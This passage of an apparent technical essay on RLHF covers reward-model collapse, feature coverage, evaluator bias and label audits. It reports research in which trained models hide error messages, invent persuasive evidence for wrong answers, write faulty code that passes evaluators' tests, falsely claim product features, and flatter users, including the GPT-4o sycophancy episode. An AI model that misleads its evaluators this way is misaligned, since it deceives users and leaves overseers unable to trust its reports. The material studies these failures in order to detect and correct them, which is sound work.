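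They demonstrated it in a simulation where each answer is a point in ten dimensions and true quality peaks at one location. The reward model, a small neural network, trained on exact quality values for the 50 most recent answers, and each of the 4,000 rounds added five new answers. The policy first moved toward the peak and then drifted away. Collapse was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network often improved the result considerably.

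The simulation is consistent with the coverage-improvement theorem, which assumes that the set of candidate policies contains the target. It shows what can happen when a similar assumption fails for the reward model. Nobody knows whether a reward model of a given size can represent the quality of work that people find hard to judge, so new labels alone cannot guarantee convergence for such work.

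Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that lowers an answer's score if retraining is likely to show that the reward model overrates it. In the simulation, this correction kept the policy near the peak, but it used the true quality values, which developers don't have. They also trained a one-billion-parameter language model for 500 rounds and compared the results on 817 questions. Leaving out ties, a version of the correction that consulted the simulated evaluator won 63.2% of the comparisons with ordinary training. A practical version, which estimates the error from how scores changed between successive reward models, won 54.6%. The correction helped in these comparisons, but they don't show that the ordinary model got worse over the rounds, so the evidence for collapse comes from the small simulations.

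### Signs that new rounds have stopped helping

Developers can watch for these failures during training, as long as evaluators can still recognize a worse answer.

The clearest warning sign is that the reward model's score rises without a matching rise in evaluators' judgements. Wolf and colleagues could measure this gap directly because they had a simulated evaluator. Developers without one need to set aside evaluators or labels that never enter training. They should also compare the highest-scoring answers separately. In the four-round experiment, the two reward models' average scores moved closer together, but their distributions still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point.

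A direct comparison between successive policies shows whether a round produced any gain. If the new policy wins 51% of 1,000 comparisons with the old one, its lead of one percentage point over an even split is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.6 points. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 10,000 comparisons. Developers also need to compare each new policy with the original, since small losses add up over the rounds.

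Falling variety in the model's responses is another sign. When both responses in a pair are nearly the same, the label carries little information, so collecting more such labels won't help much. Developers can then restart from an earlier policy or sample more widely.

If each retraining sharply lowers the reward model's scores for the answers that the last policy preferred, each round is correcting new errors, which is useful at first. If the corrections don't shrink after several rounds, the reward model may be unable to represent what evaluators want, and a larger reward model may help more than another batch of labels.

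Improvement on the trained task can hide losses elsewhere. In the XPO experiments, ordinary online DPO raised the model's win rate on one chat benchmark from 23.3% after the first round to 27.3% after the third, while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77.8% to 72.9%.

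## Relying on features that covered and uncovered answers share

A fixed dataset may contain information about an answer that the starting model never gave. If the reward depends on a few *features*, meaning properties that many responses share, labels on some responses also provide information about others. Response-level coverage, the measure used in the earlier worked bounds, leaves this out because it treats every response as a separate item.

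Suppose a worked example and a warning about a common mistake each improve an explanation of a statistical method. The data contains explanations with only the example, with only the warning, and with neither. Evaluators prefer each of the first two to the plain explanation in 62% of comparisons, which is a reward gap of 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the two gains add, we can predict that an explanation with both, even if no one has written one yet, would have a reward 1 higher than the plain one and that evaluators would prefer it 73% of the time.

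### Coverage measured through features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards of the form $r(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$. Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ known features and $\theta$ is a list of unknown weights. Because labels only reflect reward differences, a pair reveals something about a weight only if its two responses differ in that feature. The following matrix records how much the features differ across the $n$ pairs:

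$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)\big)\big(\phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)\big)^\top$$

The *feature coverage* of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$F^\pi = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\bar\phi_\pi - v)$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature list of the policy's responses and $v$ is a reference point, such as the features of a common response. As with the coverage coefficient, smaller is better. $F^\pi$ is small if many pairs in the data differ in the same direction as the policy's responses differ from the reference point.

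In the example, the three kinds of explanation have features (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). If they are equally frequent and the two responses in each pair are independent draws, then

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The explanation with both merits has features (1,1). Its coverage, measured from (0,0), is the sum of the four entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is 9. Its response-level coefficient is infinite because this explanation never appears in the data. For an explanation with only the worked example, both measures equal 3.

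If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for a pessimistic learner is

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \big(2 + e^{s} + e^{-s}\big)\sqrt{\frac{F^{\pi^\star}\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{n}}$$

where $s$ caps the size of any reward. With a million labels, a 5% chance of failure, $s = 1$ and the hidden constant set to 1, the allowed shortfall against the unseen explanation is 0.034.

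(Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, which removes an ambiguity when every response has its own feature. The example doesn't need that condition.)

Larger examples show what kind of data helps. Coverage is again measured from a response with none of the merits.

| Data | Answer to be covered | Its frequency in the data | Feature coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither merit, or one of two | Both merits | 0 | 9 |
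| No merit, or one of ten | All ten merits | 0 | 605 |
| Ten merits, each present in a random half of the answers | All ten merits | 1 in 1,024 | 20 |
| Thirty merits, each present in a random half of the answers | All thirty merits | 1 in a billion | 60 |

In the last row, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and each merit counts equally, a million labels give an allowed shortfall of 0.23. The certified value is therefore 0.77 for an answer the dataset almost certainly doesn't contain, compared with the data's average of 0.5. The response-level bound already gave no guarantee at one in a million. Answers that mix their merits freely are much more informative than answers that show one merit at a time.

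Learners still need pessimism when answers share features. Zhu and colleagues construct a linear problem with four responses in which a learner that simply maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels it has. On the same problem, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks toward zero as labels are added.

### Directions the data never shows

We can add a third feature that is 0 in all three kinds of explanation, such as the use of a proof technique that appears in none of the sampled answers. If the new answer has features (1,1,1), its coverage is infinite again, because no pair in the data differs in the third feature. That feature's weight could be large and positive or large and negative without affecting the labels. Zhu and colleagues' theorem still applies if a small constant is added to $\Sigma$, but then the bound never falls below roughly the largest weight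 the class allows, however many labels of the same kind are collected. If the new answer also has a 0 for the third feature, its coverage stays at 9.

The data can miss a direction in feature space even if every feature varies. If the plain explanation is removed from the data, each pair compares an example with a warning. The labels then show which of the two is worth more, but not whether either is worth anything. Adding a warning to an explanation with an example could therefore make it better or worse, and the coverage of the combined explanation is infinite.

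Zhan and colleagues prove a related result for responses made of many steps. Even if the data covers every step of a good response reasonably well, any method loses at least a fixed amount on some problem, because evaluators label whole responses. A long answer is therefore not necessarily covered just because each of its sentences resembles sentences in the data.

### Realizability as a claim about unseen answers

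The prediction for the combined explanation assumed that the two merits add up, but they might not. An explanation with both could be so long that readers can't follow it, and its true reward could be no higher than the plain explanation's. The additive model would still fit every label in the data perfectly, but its prediction for the combined explanation would be too high by 1.

Mathematically, this is another case of the missing third feature. A feature equal to the product of the first two is 0 for every sampled explanation and 1 for the combined one. Coverage is finite if the model omits this feature and infinite if it includes it, and we cannot determine from the data which model is right.

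Theorists often treat realizability, here the assumption that the class contains the true reward, as a technical condition, but it is what justifies extrapolating to unsampled answers. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) states the coverage condition in a form that shows this dependence. For every reward in the class, the average squared error on the target policy's responses must be at most $C$ times the average squared error on the data.

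A richer class of reward functions is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also contains more functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. If the class contains every possible function, shared features no longer help predict the rewards of uncovered answers.

Agarwal et al. and Kim et al. both say that their results still hold, with some extra error, when the class only approximately contains the truth. This helps only if the approximation also holds on the uncovered answers in question, and the example shows that a perfect fit on the sampled answers does not ensure that.

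For language models, Zhu and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pretrained model with its last layer removed, and they treat these features as fixed. But they acknowledge that in practice developers often keep training the whole network on the labels, which makes the features depend on the same limited data as the weights.

### Small training error, large loss

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarizes a 2025 conference paper by Fluri and colleagues on how badly a reward model can fail if it is accurate on its training data. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with a small average error on it leads, after optimization, to a policy with a small loss in true reward. They call a failure of this condition an *error-regret mismatch*.

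The main example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose one such style makes up 1 in 10,000 training answers and has a true reward of 0, while the best answers have a reward of 1. A reward model that scores this style at 1.1 and everything else correctly has an average error of only 0.00011. A policy that maximizes the learned reward uses the harmful style every time.

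Diverse data doesn't solve the problem if there are enough bad styles. If 2,000 harmful styles have no answers in common, at least one of them makes up no more than 1 in 2,000 answers in any dataset. A reward model can then be badly wrong about that style while barely raising its average error. For this reason, the paper finds that some problems have no safe data distribution. If the data has full support, a small enough error guarantees safety, but the required error depends on the rarest case and is usually too small to achieve.

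A KL penalty does not rule out the mismatch either. The paper proves that a policy trained with standard RLHF can do badly if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability. This fits the earlier calculation, where a worthless one-in-a-million response came to dominate the policy's output despite a KL penalty.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if no real training run would produce that model. Lukas acknowledges this and calls the results "weak evidence" that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use.

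Feature coverage prevents the mismatch. In the two-feature example, any reward function in the class with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the pairs in the data has an error of at most $\sqrt{9} \times 0.01 = 0.03$ on the combined explanation, relative to the plain one. A neural network, however, can easily represent "spaces replaced by emojis" as a feature of its own. The reply therefore depends on training not giving such features large, wrong weights. The theorems about linear rewards don't establish this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

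### Testing the assumptions

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on labels kept out of training. Jiang and Xie recall the standard guarantee for this check. With 10,000 test pairs, it puts the measured accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only for pairs from the same source as the test pairs, so a reward model could pass the check and still fail on every kind of answer that source doesn't produce.

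Testing extrapolation requires holding out a whole kind of answer rather than a random sample. Which kind to hold out depends on the assumption being tested.

| Assumption | Test | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward lies in the assumed class | Leave out answers that combine several merits, then compare predictions with labels on them | Combinations that evaluators can't judge |
| The features are the right ones | Build pairs in which a suspected shortcut, such as length, favours the worse answer | Shortcuts that nobody suspects |
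| Beyond-human answers bring no new feature that matters | Leave out the hardest tasks and measure how accuracy falls as difficulty rises | Features that first matter beyond the hardest labelled task |

The first test can be run with little data. In the example, the additive model predicts that the combined explanation beats the plain one 73% of the time. If the merits cancel, the rate is 50%. With 400 comparisons, the sampling error is about 2 points, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

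Developers can also calculate the feature coverage of new answers without labels, using the last layer of the reward model as the feature list. A very large value is a useful warning, but a small one is much less reassuring because the calculation misses any property that the network doesn't represent.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) argues that it is hard, by definition, to know whether a reward model works where nobody can measure quality. It proposes testing on loosely analogous changes that people can measure, and supplies 69 of them. Reward models built on LLaMA, an open model family, did remarkably well on the extreme changes. But on pairs designed to expose particular shortcuts, they often favoured text that resembled ordinary internet writing over text that followed the instruction, and they often failed when the prompt offered \$100 for answering incorrectly. Good results on a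 large, obvious change in subject therefore don't show that a reward model has learned the intended feature.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

The test closest to the beyond-human case leaves the hardest tasks out of training. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained reward models only on levels 1 to 3, then used them to choose among solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. They trained some of the reward models on human labels for each step of a solution, and others on whether the final answer was correct.

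The reward models helped most when used to weight votes. The experimenters sampled many solutions to each problem, added up the reward scores of the solutions that reached each final answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. This beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. Picking the single highest-scoring solution worked less well, which the experimenters suggest may be due to overoptimization.

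Reinforcement learning against these rewards gave a weaker result on the hard problems. The table shows one of the series, with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on all problems, adding the easy-trained reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |

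The test set has about 260 hard problems, so the gain from 12.2% to 14.9% is seven problems, and the last row adds only two over the row above. The experiment supports the claim that reward models trained on easy problems can help select answers to hard ones, but it is weak evidence that optimizing a policy against these models produces much new ability.

Sun and colleagues found a similar selection effect in programming. They used a reward model trained on introductory exercises to choose among 16 programs that a 34-billion-parameter model wrote for each problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from 0 to 3 out of 100.

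Neither experiment's results include how often the reward model ranks two hard answers correctly, which the coverage argument depends on. A reward model can improve selection while making many ranking errors. The labels also recorded whether answers were correct, not which answer was preferred.

The results fit the idea of shared features. A hard solution often consists of steps that look like those in easy ones, arranged in a longer or less obvious way. But the longer a solution is, the less likely a reward model is to judge every step correctly. If it judges each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all the steps correctly 82% of the time for a ten-step solution, but only 36% of the time for a fifty-step one.

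*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reported a more encouraging result. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, across questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and engineering. The study tested models that answer questions, not models that judge answers.

The later paper *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) gives more reason for caution. It sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels based on models' success rates. Across model families and sizes, training on one level helped less the further the test level was from it, whether easier or harder. If reward models behave the same way, success one level above the training data is weak evidence of success five levels above it.

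By contrast, *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Training on grade-school arithmetic and training on very hard mathematics problems both produced large gains, with final average scores within two points of each other. A mixture of difficulties generally worked better than either extreme. But the teacher was available throughout, so the students had guidance that a reward model extrapolating from old labels lacks.

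Evidence on how well reward models generalize is mixed. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tested a mathematics reward model on problems whose answers are difficult for a program to verify, and concluded that reward modelling can generalize to them. But an answer can be hard to verify merely because it has an unusual form, so generalizing to these problems does not necessarily mean generalizing to harder ones. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) reports that most reward models are built for narrow domains and often generalize weakly across tasks.

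Whether premise 2 is plausible depends on why an answer is beyond human evaluators. A proof may be too long to check in the time available but still consist of familiar kinds of inference. Labels on shorter proofs are then informative about it, and developers can measure how quickly accuracy falls as proofs get longer. The premise is much less plausible for advice on an institution meant to last fifty years. Whether a plan survives that long may depend on properties that never varied among the plans evaluators compared, or that evaluators could not notice. No set of easier planning tasks would then reveal how much weight those properties should get.

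## Checking whether the labels are systematically wrong

Every bound so far assumes that the labels follow the true reward apart from random noise. *Systematic evaluator error*, a mistake that evaluators make in the same direction each time, breaks that assumption. For answers that are hard to judge, this error is a worse problem than poor coverage, which developers can reduce by collecting more data.

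### Adding bias to the bound

Suppose evaluators label responses as if the reward were $r(x,a) + b(x,a)$. Here $r$ is the true reward and $b$ is the *bias*, the amount by which evaluators overrate a response. Let $B(\pi)$ be the average bias of a policy's responses, just as $J(\pi)$ is their average true reward. A coverage bound then limits the shortfall in the sum of the two:

$$\big[J(\pi^\star) + B(\pi^\star)\big] - \big[J(\hat\pi) + B(\hat\pi)\big] \le \varepsilon_n$$

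where $\varepsilon_n$ is whatever the bound allows with $n$ labels. Moving the bias terms to the right gives the true loss:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon_n + B(\hat\pi) - B(\pi^\star)$$

More data shrinks $\varepsilon_n$ but does not change the other two terms. A bias that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. If the bias always lies between −0.05 and 0.05, it adds at most 0.1 to the loss, so small errors weaken the guarantee only slightly. But training favours responses with a high $r + b$, and therefore tends to favour those with a high $b$.

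An example with two answers shows the effect.

| Answer | True reward | Bias | Reward that the labels reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The reference policy gives each answer half the time, so coverage is excellent. With unlimited labels, only one reward function fits them, up to an added constant. Pessimism guards against uncertainty about the reward, and here there is none. The pessimistic learner always gives the wrong answer, whose true reward is 0.5 lower than the correct answer's. It also does worse than the reference policy, which averages a true reward of 0.65, even though the apparent reward rises from 0.95 to 1.

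In this example, collecting more labels makes the learner less likely to rank the correct answer first. Unbiased evaluators would prefer the correct answer in 62% of comparisons, but these evaluators prefer it in 47.5%. The learner has about a 31% chance of ranking the correct answer first after 100 comparisons of the two answers, and less than a one-in-a-million chance after 10,000.

As in the earlier overoptimization example, a KL penalty reduces the damage but does not prevent it. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the optimized policy gives the wrong answer 73% of the time and scores 0.53, still below the reference policy.

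### Noise, corruption and systematic error

Evaluators can be wrong in several ways, and the remedies differ.

| Kind of error | Example | Do more labels help? | Do robust methods help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A tired evaluator marks the wrong answer in 20% of pairs, whatever they contain | Yes | Rarely needed |
| Corrupted labels | A few evaluators falsify their labels | Not reliably | Yes, if most labels are sound |
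| Systematic error | Most evaluators overrate confident answers | No | Only if someone has identified the error |

Random noise weakens the signal without reversing it. If unbiased evaluators flipped 20% of their labels at random, 57% of the labels in the example would still favor the correct answer.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles corrupted labels by allowing each label $i$ its own shift $\xi_i$, so that the probability of preferring response $a$ to $a'$ is $\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,a') + \xi_i)$. Training penalizes the total size of the shifts, which keeps most of them at zero. A label gets a nonzero shift only if it contradicts the fitted reward strongly enough, and the shift limits that label's influence on the fitted reward. Chen and colleagues prove error rates for corrupted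 data that match the best known rates for clean data.

The method cannot fix the two-answer example. A reward function that scores the wrong answer 0.1 higher than the correct one fits the labels perfectly with every shift at zero, so there are no outliers to discount.

Chen and colleagues handle evaluators' preference for long answers separately. They leave the length bias in the reward model, then subtract a penalty proportional to length when they optimize the policy. This works because length is easy to measure and researchers already knew about the bias, so the method can't correct a bias that nobody has identified.

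### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Careful evaluators can also be systematically wrong if they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses evaluators who see only a record of an AI system's work. They form beliefs about what probably happened and prefer the record with the higher expected reward under those beliefs. Standard preference training then optimizes how good the work looks to them.

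In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can run the installation normally, skip it, or run it with a command that suppresses error messages. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the command hid the error messages.

For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −1.5 and skipping 0, and half of all attempts succeed. If evaluators who see an empty log think a hidden failure is 20% likely, they value the empty log at −0.3.

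| Behaviour | True value | Value as evaluators see it |
|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.3 |

Preference training selects for hiding the errors. In the notation above, hiding them has an average bias of 0.6. With these numbers, normal logging scores higher only if evaluators who see an empty log think a hidden failure is more than two-thirds likely.

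Too much suspicion causes a different fault. In a second example, the log shows nothing after a successful installation, and sceptical evaluators suspect that the assistant did nothing. Training then favours a long, detailed log that the evaluators would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means sacrificing real value to avoid looking bad, and they call the first fault *deceptive inflation*. They prove that if each event always produces the same record, and the policy that looks best is not the one that is best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults.

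The labels can still determine the true total reward of each course of events, up to a constant, under two conditions. Developers must know what evaluators believe when they see each possible record. There must also be no *ambiguity*, meaning a way to change the rewards of events without changing the evaluators' expected reward for any record. If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluators' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward.

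The example with the detailed log meets the second condition, but the one with hidden errors does not. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the labels constrain only an average of the rewards for those two cases. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity in that case.

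The first condition is harder to meet in practice. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not form beliefs about everything that happens in a complicated environment, and nobody has a reliable model of what an evaluator assumes about a long piece of work.

### An early experiment with human evaluators

The theory predicts that training will find evaluators' errors if they are large enough. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people, using two tasks with known answers.

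The first task was answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Then 35 recruits, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run the program and write tests for it.

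The question-answering model trained against one of two reward models, a task-specific one based on people's judgements of arguments or a general one based on votes from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. For each task, the evaluators then judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions, without knowing which model had written them.

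| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluator error, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators became less accurate than a coin toss, even though they earned twice as much for a correct judgement. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

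A later re-analysis weakens this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the training code. According to their article on ICLR Blogposts, these bugs left the policy unable to learn correct answers, so persuasion was the natural thing for it to learn. In the programming task, the code truncated about 35% of the prompts. When they fixed the bugs and reran the question-answering setting with the general reward and a newer model, training appeared to improve true performance greatly. They did not rerun the other two settings. In a LessWrong summary, they say they do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

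The 2024 error rates are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but they may still be informative about tasks that a model cannot do. When a policy can earn approval by answering correctly, training may teach it to do that, but when correct answers are beyond its ability, it can gain approval only by exploiting the bias. This is a real danger in beyond-human work, which will probably include many tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

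### Later evidence on approval and truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop to measure customers' true benefit. A chatbot has access to the features of three products and advises a customer who doesn't. Buying nothing is worth 0, buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1, and buying a suitable one is worth more the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option. A 70-billion-parameter language model simulated the customer and supplied the preference labels.

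When the simulated customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose throughout training while their true benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer wanted. When the customers instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, both satisfaction and true benefit rose.

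Showing evaluators the outcome gives them the information that Lang and colleagues' evaluators lacked. This is possible only when the outcome is available or can be simulated without repeating the chatbot's claims.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split. After preference training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, but misleading language became more common. In a marketplace test, training substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. In a test of political neutrality, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

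In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) examine one bias, sycophancy, in more detail. They define it as agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons, which removes the coverage term, and ask when optimization makes sycophancy more common. The answer depends on pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the error.

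For each such pair, we can compute the log-odds that evaluators prefer the agreeing response. Under Bradley-Terry, the average of these log-odds equals the average gap in learned reward between agreement and correction. If this average is positive, mild optimization increases agreement. Strong optimization depends more on the highest-scoring responses, so it can reduce agreement instead.

The average log-odds can be negative for a type of response that wins most comparisons. If evaluators prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. But its average log-odds is about −0.1, so the learned reward is slightly higher for correction.

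Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

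This is better evidence of the mechanism than a before-and-after comparison, because the measured gap predicted the direction of the change. It also shows that the bias was absent or too weak on most of the questions. However, the experiment measured reward models, not the labels they were trained on, so part of the gap could come from imperfect fitting.

They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than in the original model. As with the length penalty, developers need to know what to penalize. They also need a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong.

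### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when approval is a poor measure of quality. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

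The checks before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response.

The trial could not reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether users liked the answers at the time. Such a test shares the labels' bias, so a policy that exploits the bias will tend to pass. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, since people may reward agreement with their own mistakes. Users who give thumbs ratings are labeling responses to their own prompts, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

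The account is limited evidence because OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The company also recovered quickly because people can recognize flattery once they look for it. A subtle error in a long technical argument might have gone uncorrected much longer.

### What it costs to locate a bias

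If bias affects only some prompts, developers might hope to find them and collect extra labels there. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) tries to calculate how much labeling this would take. In its model, evaluators tend to favor one answer on a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts and choose between answers with equal probability on the rest. The model's two possible worlds differ in the true rewards on the affected prompts. On those prompts, evaluators pick the truly better answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other.

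Gaikwad derives a lower bound on the loss that shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. He then argues that an oracle that flags the affected prompts is enough to reduce the loss to any chosen level $\eta$, using at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

queries, where $\gamma$ is the reward at stake on the affected prompts.

The second claim fails for ordinary preference labels when there are two answers and the better answer differs between the two worlds. Suppose A is better in the first world and evaluators choose it 60% of the time. In the second world, B is better, but evaluators choose it only 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so collecting more of them can't show which world is real. Any learner loses at least half of $\gamma$ in one of them. Flagging the affected prompts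 doesn't help, because developers still don't know which way the evaluators are wrong.

The calculation does work for a different kind of data. It treats each observation as a record of whether the evaluator picked the truly better answer, which is what an audit produces when someone checks labels against the truth. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 115 checked pairs on flagged prompts are enough to learn the direction of the error with 90% confidence. If only 1% of prompts are affected and nothing flags them, a random audit has to check about 11,500 pairs to include that many, and it still has to distinguish them from the rest. A good flag therefore saves a great deal of expensive checking. (Gaikwad's formula hides this saving because it counts every prompt drawn, including those the oracle rejects.)

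Finding a good flag is difficult. Gaikwad suggests looking for prompts on which two separately trained preference models disagree, but this would miss an error shared by all the evaluators, because both models would learn it. Gaikwad also suggests training a classifier to predict where a preference model errs on an audited sample. This is more promising because it uses information from outside the labels.

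The model also assumes that the lean is equally strong on all affected prompts and constant over time. Gaikwad extends the bound to a lean that varies between prompts, but the lean may also change during training, because the policy's answers will change and evaluators may make different errors on the new ones.

### The case for trusting the labels

Defenders of preference training can reply that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who cannot factor a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. If evaluators are nearly always right, few labels can be systematically wrong.

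Bias also has to be large to change a choice. In the two-answer example, a bias of 0.4 would have left the persuasive answer at 0.8, below the correct answer's 0.9, and a learner with enough labels would still have chosen the correct answer.

Many errors also occur because evaluators have too little time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people produced the official answers without a time limit. People could therefore judge those questions given enough time, but the experiment's evaluators had only three minutes. Developers can pay for slower, better-informed labels on a sample and use them to estimate how wrong the fast labels are.

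High average accuracy is still weak protection because, as in the error-regret mismatch, an optimized policy can concentrate on the rare answers that evaluators badly overrate. Any assessment of the labels therefore has to include the answers that optimization makes more likely.

A model trained on flawed labels can also be less flawed than the labels. Later sections discuss models that become more accurate than their weak supervisors, and evaluators who judge better with assistance. The bias still needs to be measured in both cases.

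Label errors can be measured where people eventually learn the truth. Forecasts turn out right or wrong, hidden defects in programs surface, and customers discover whether a product suits them. A plan meant to last fifty years can't be checked this way, and a low error rate on forecasts for next month is weak evidence of how accurately people judge such a plan.

### An audit of the labels

To audit the labels, developers can estimate $B(\hat\pi) - B(\pi^\star)$ on prompts where someone can establish the truth. This difference is the average amount by which evaluators overrate the learned policy relative to the comparator.

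1. **Assemble prompts with reliable answers.** These can be problems with verified solutions, resolved forecasts, or documents that experts have examined without a time limit. They should resemble the intended work and range from easy to hard. Developers must keep them out of training.
2. **Pair the two policies' answers.** One response in each pair comes from the learned policy and the other from the comparator. If the comparator is the best of 11 samples, the known truth can play the perfect judge. Developers should also examine the learned policy's highest-scoring answers separately, since rare large errors are most likely to appear there.
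3. **Collect ordinary labels.** Evaluators work under their usual instructions and time limits and don't know which policy wrote which answer.
4. **Collect informed labels on the same pairs.** These evaluators know the verified answer or the eventual outcome and have as much time as they need. They should not be the people whose approval served as the training signal.
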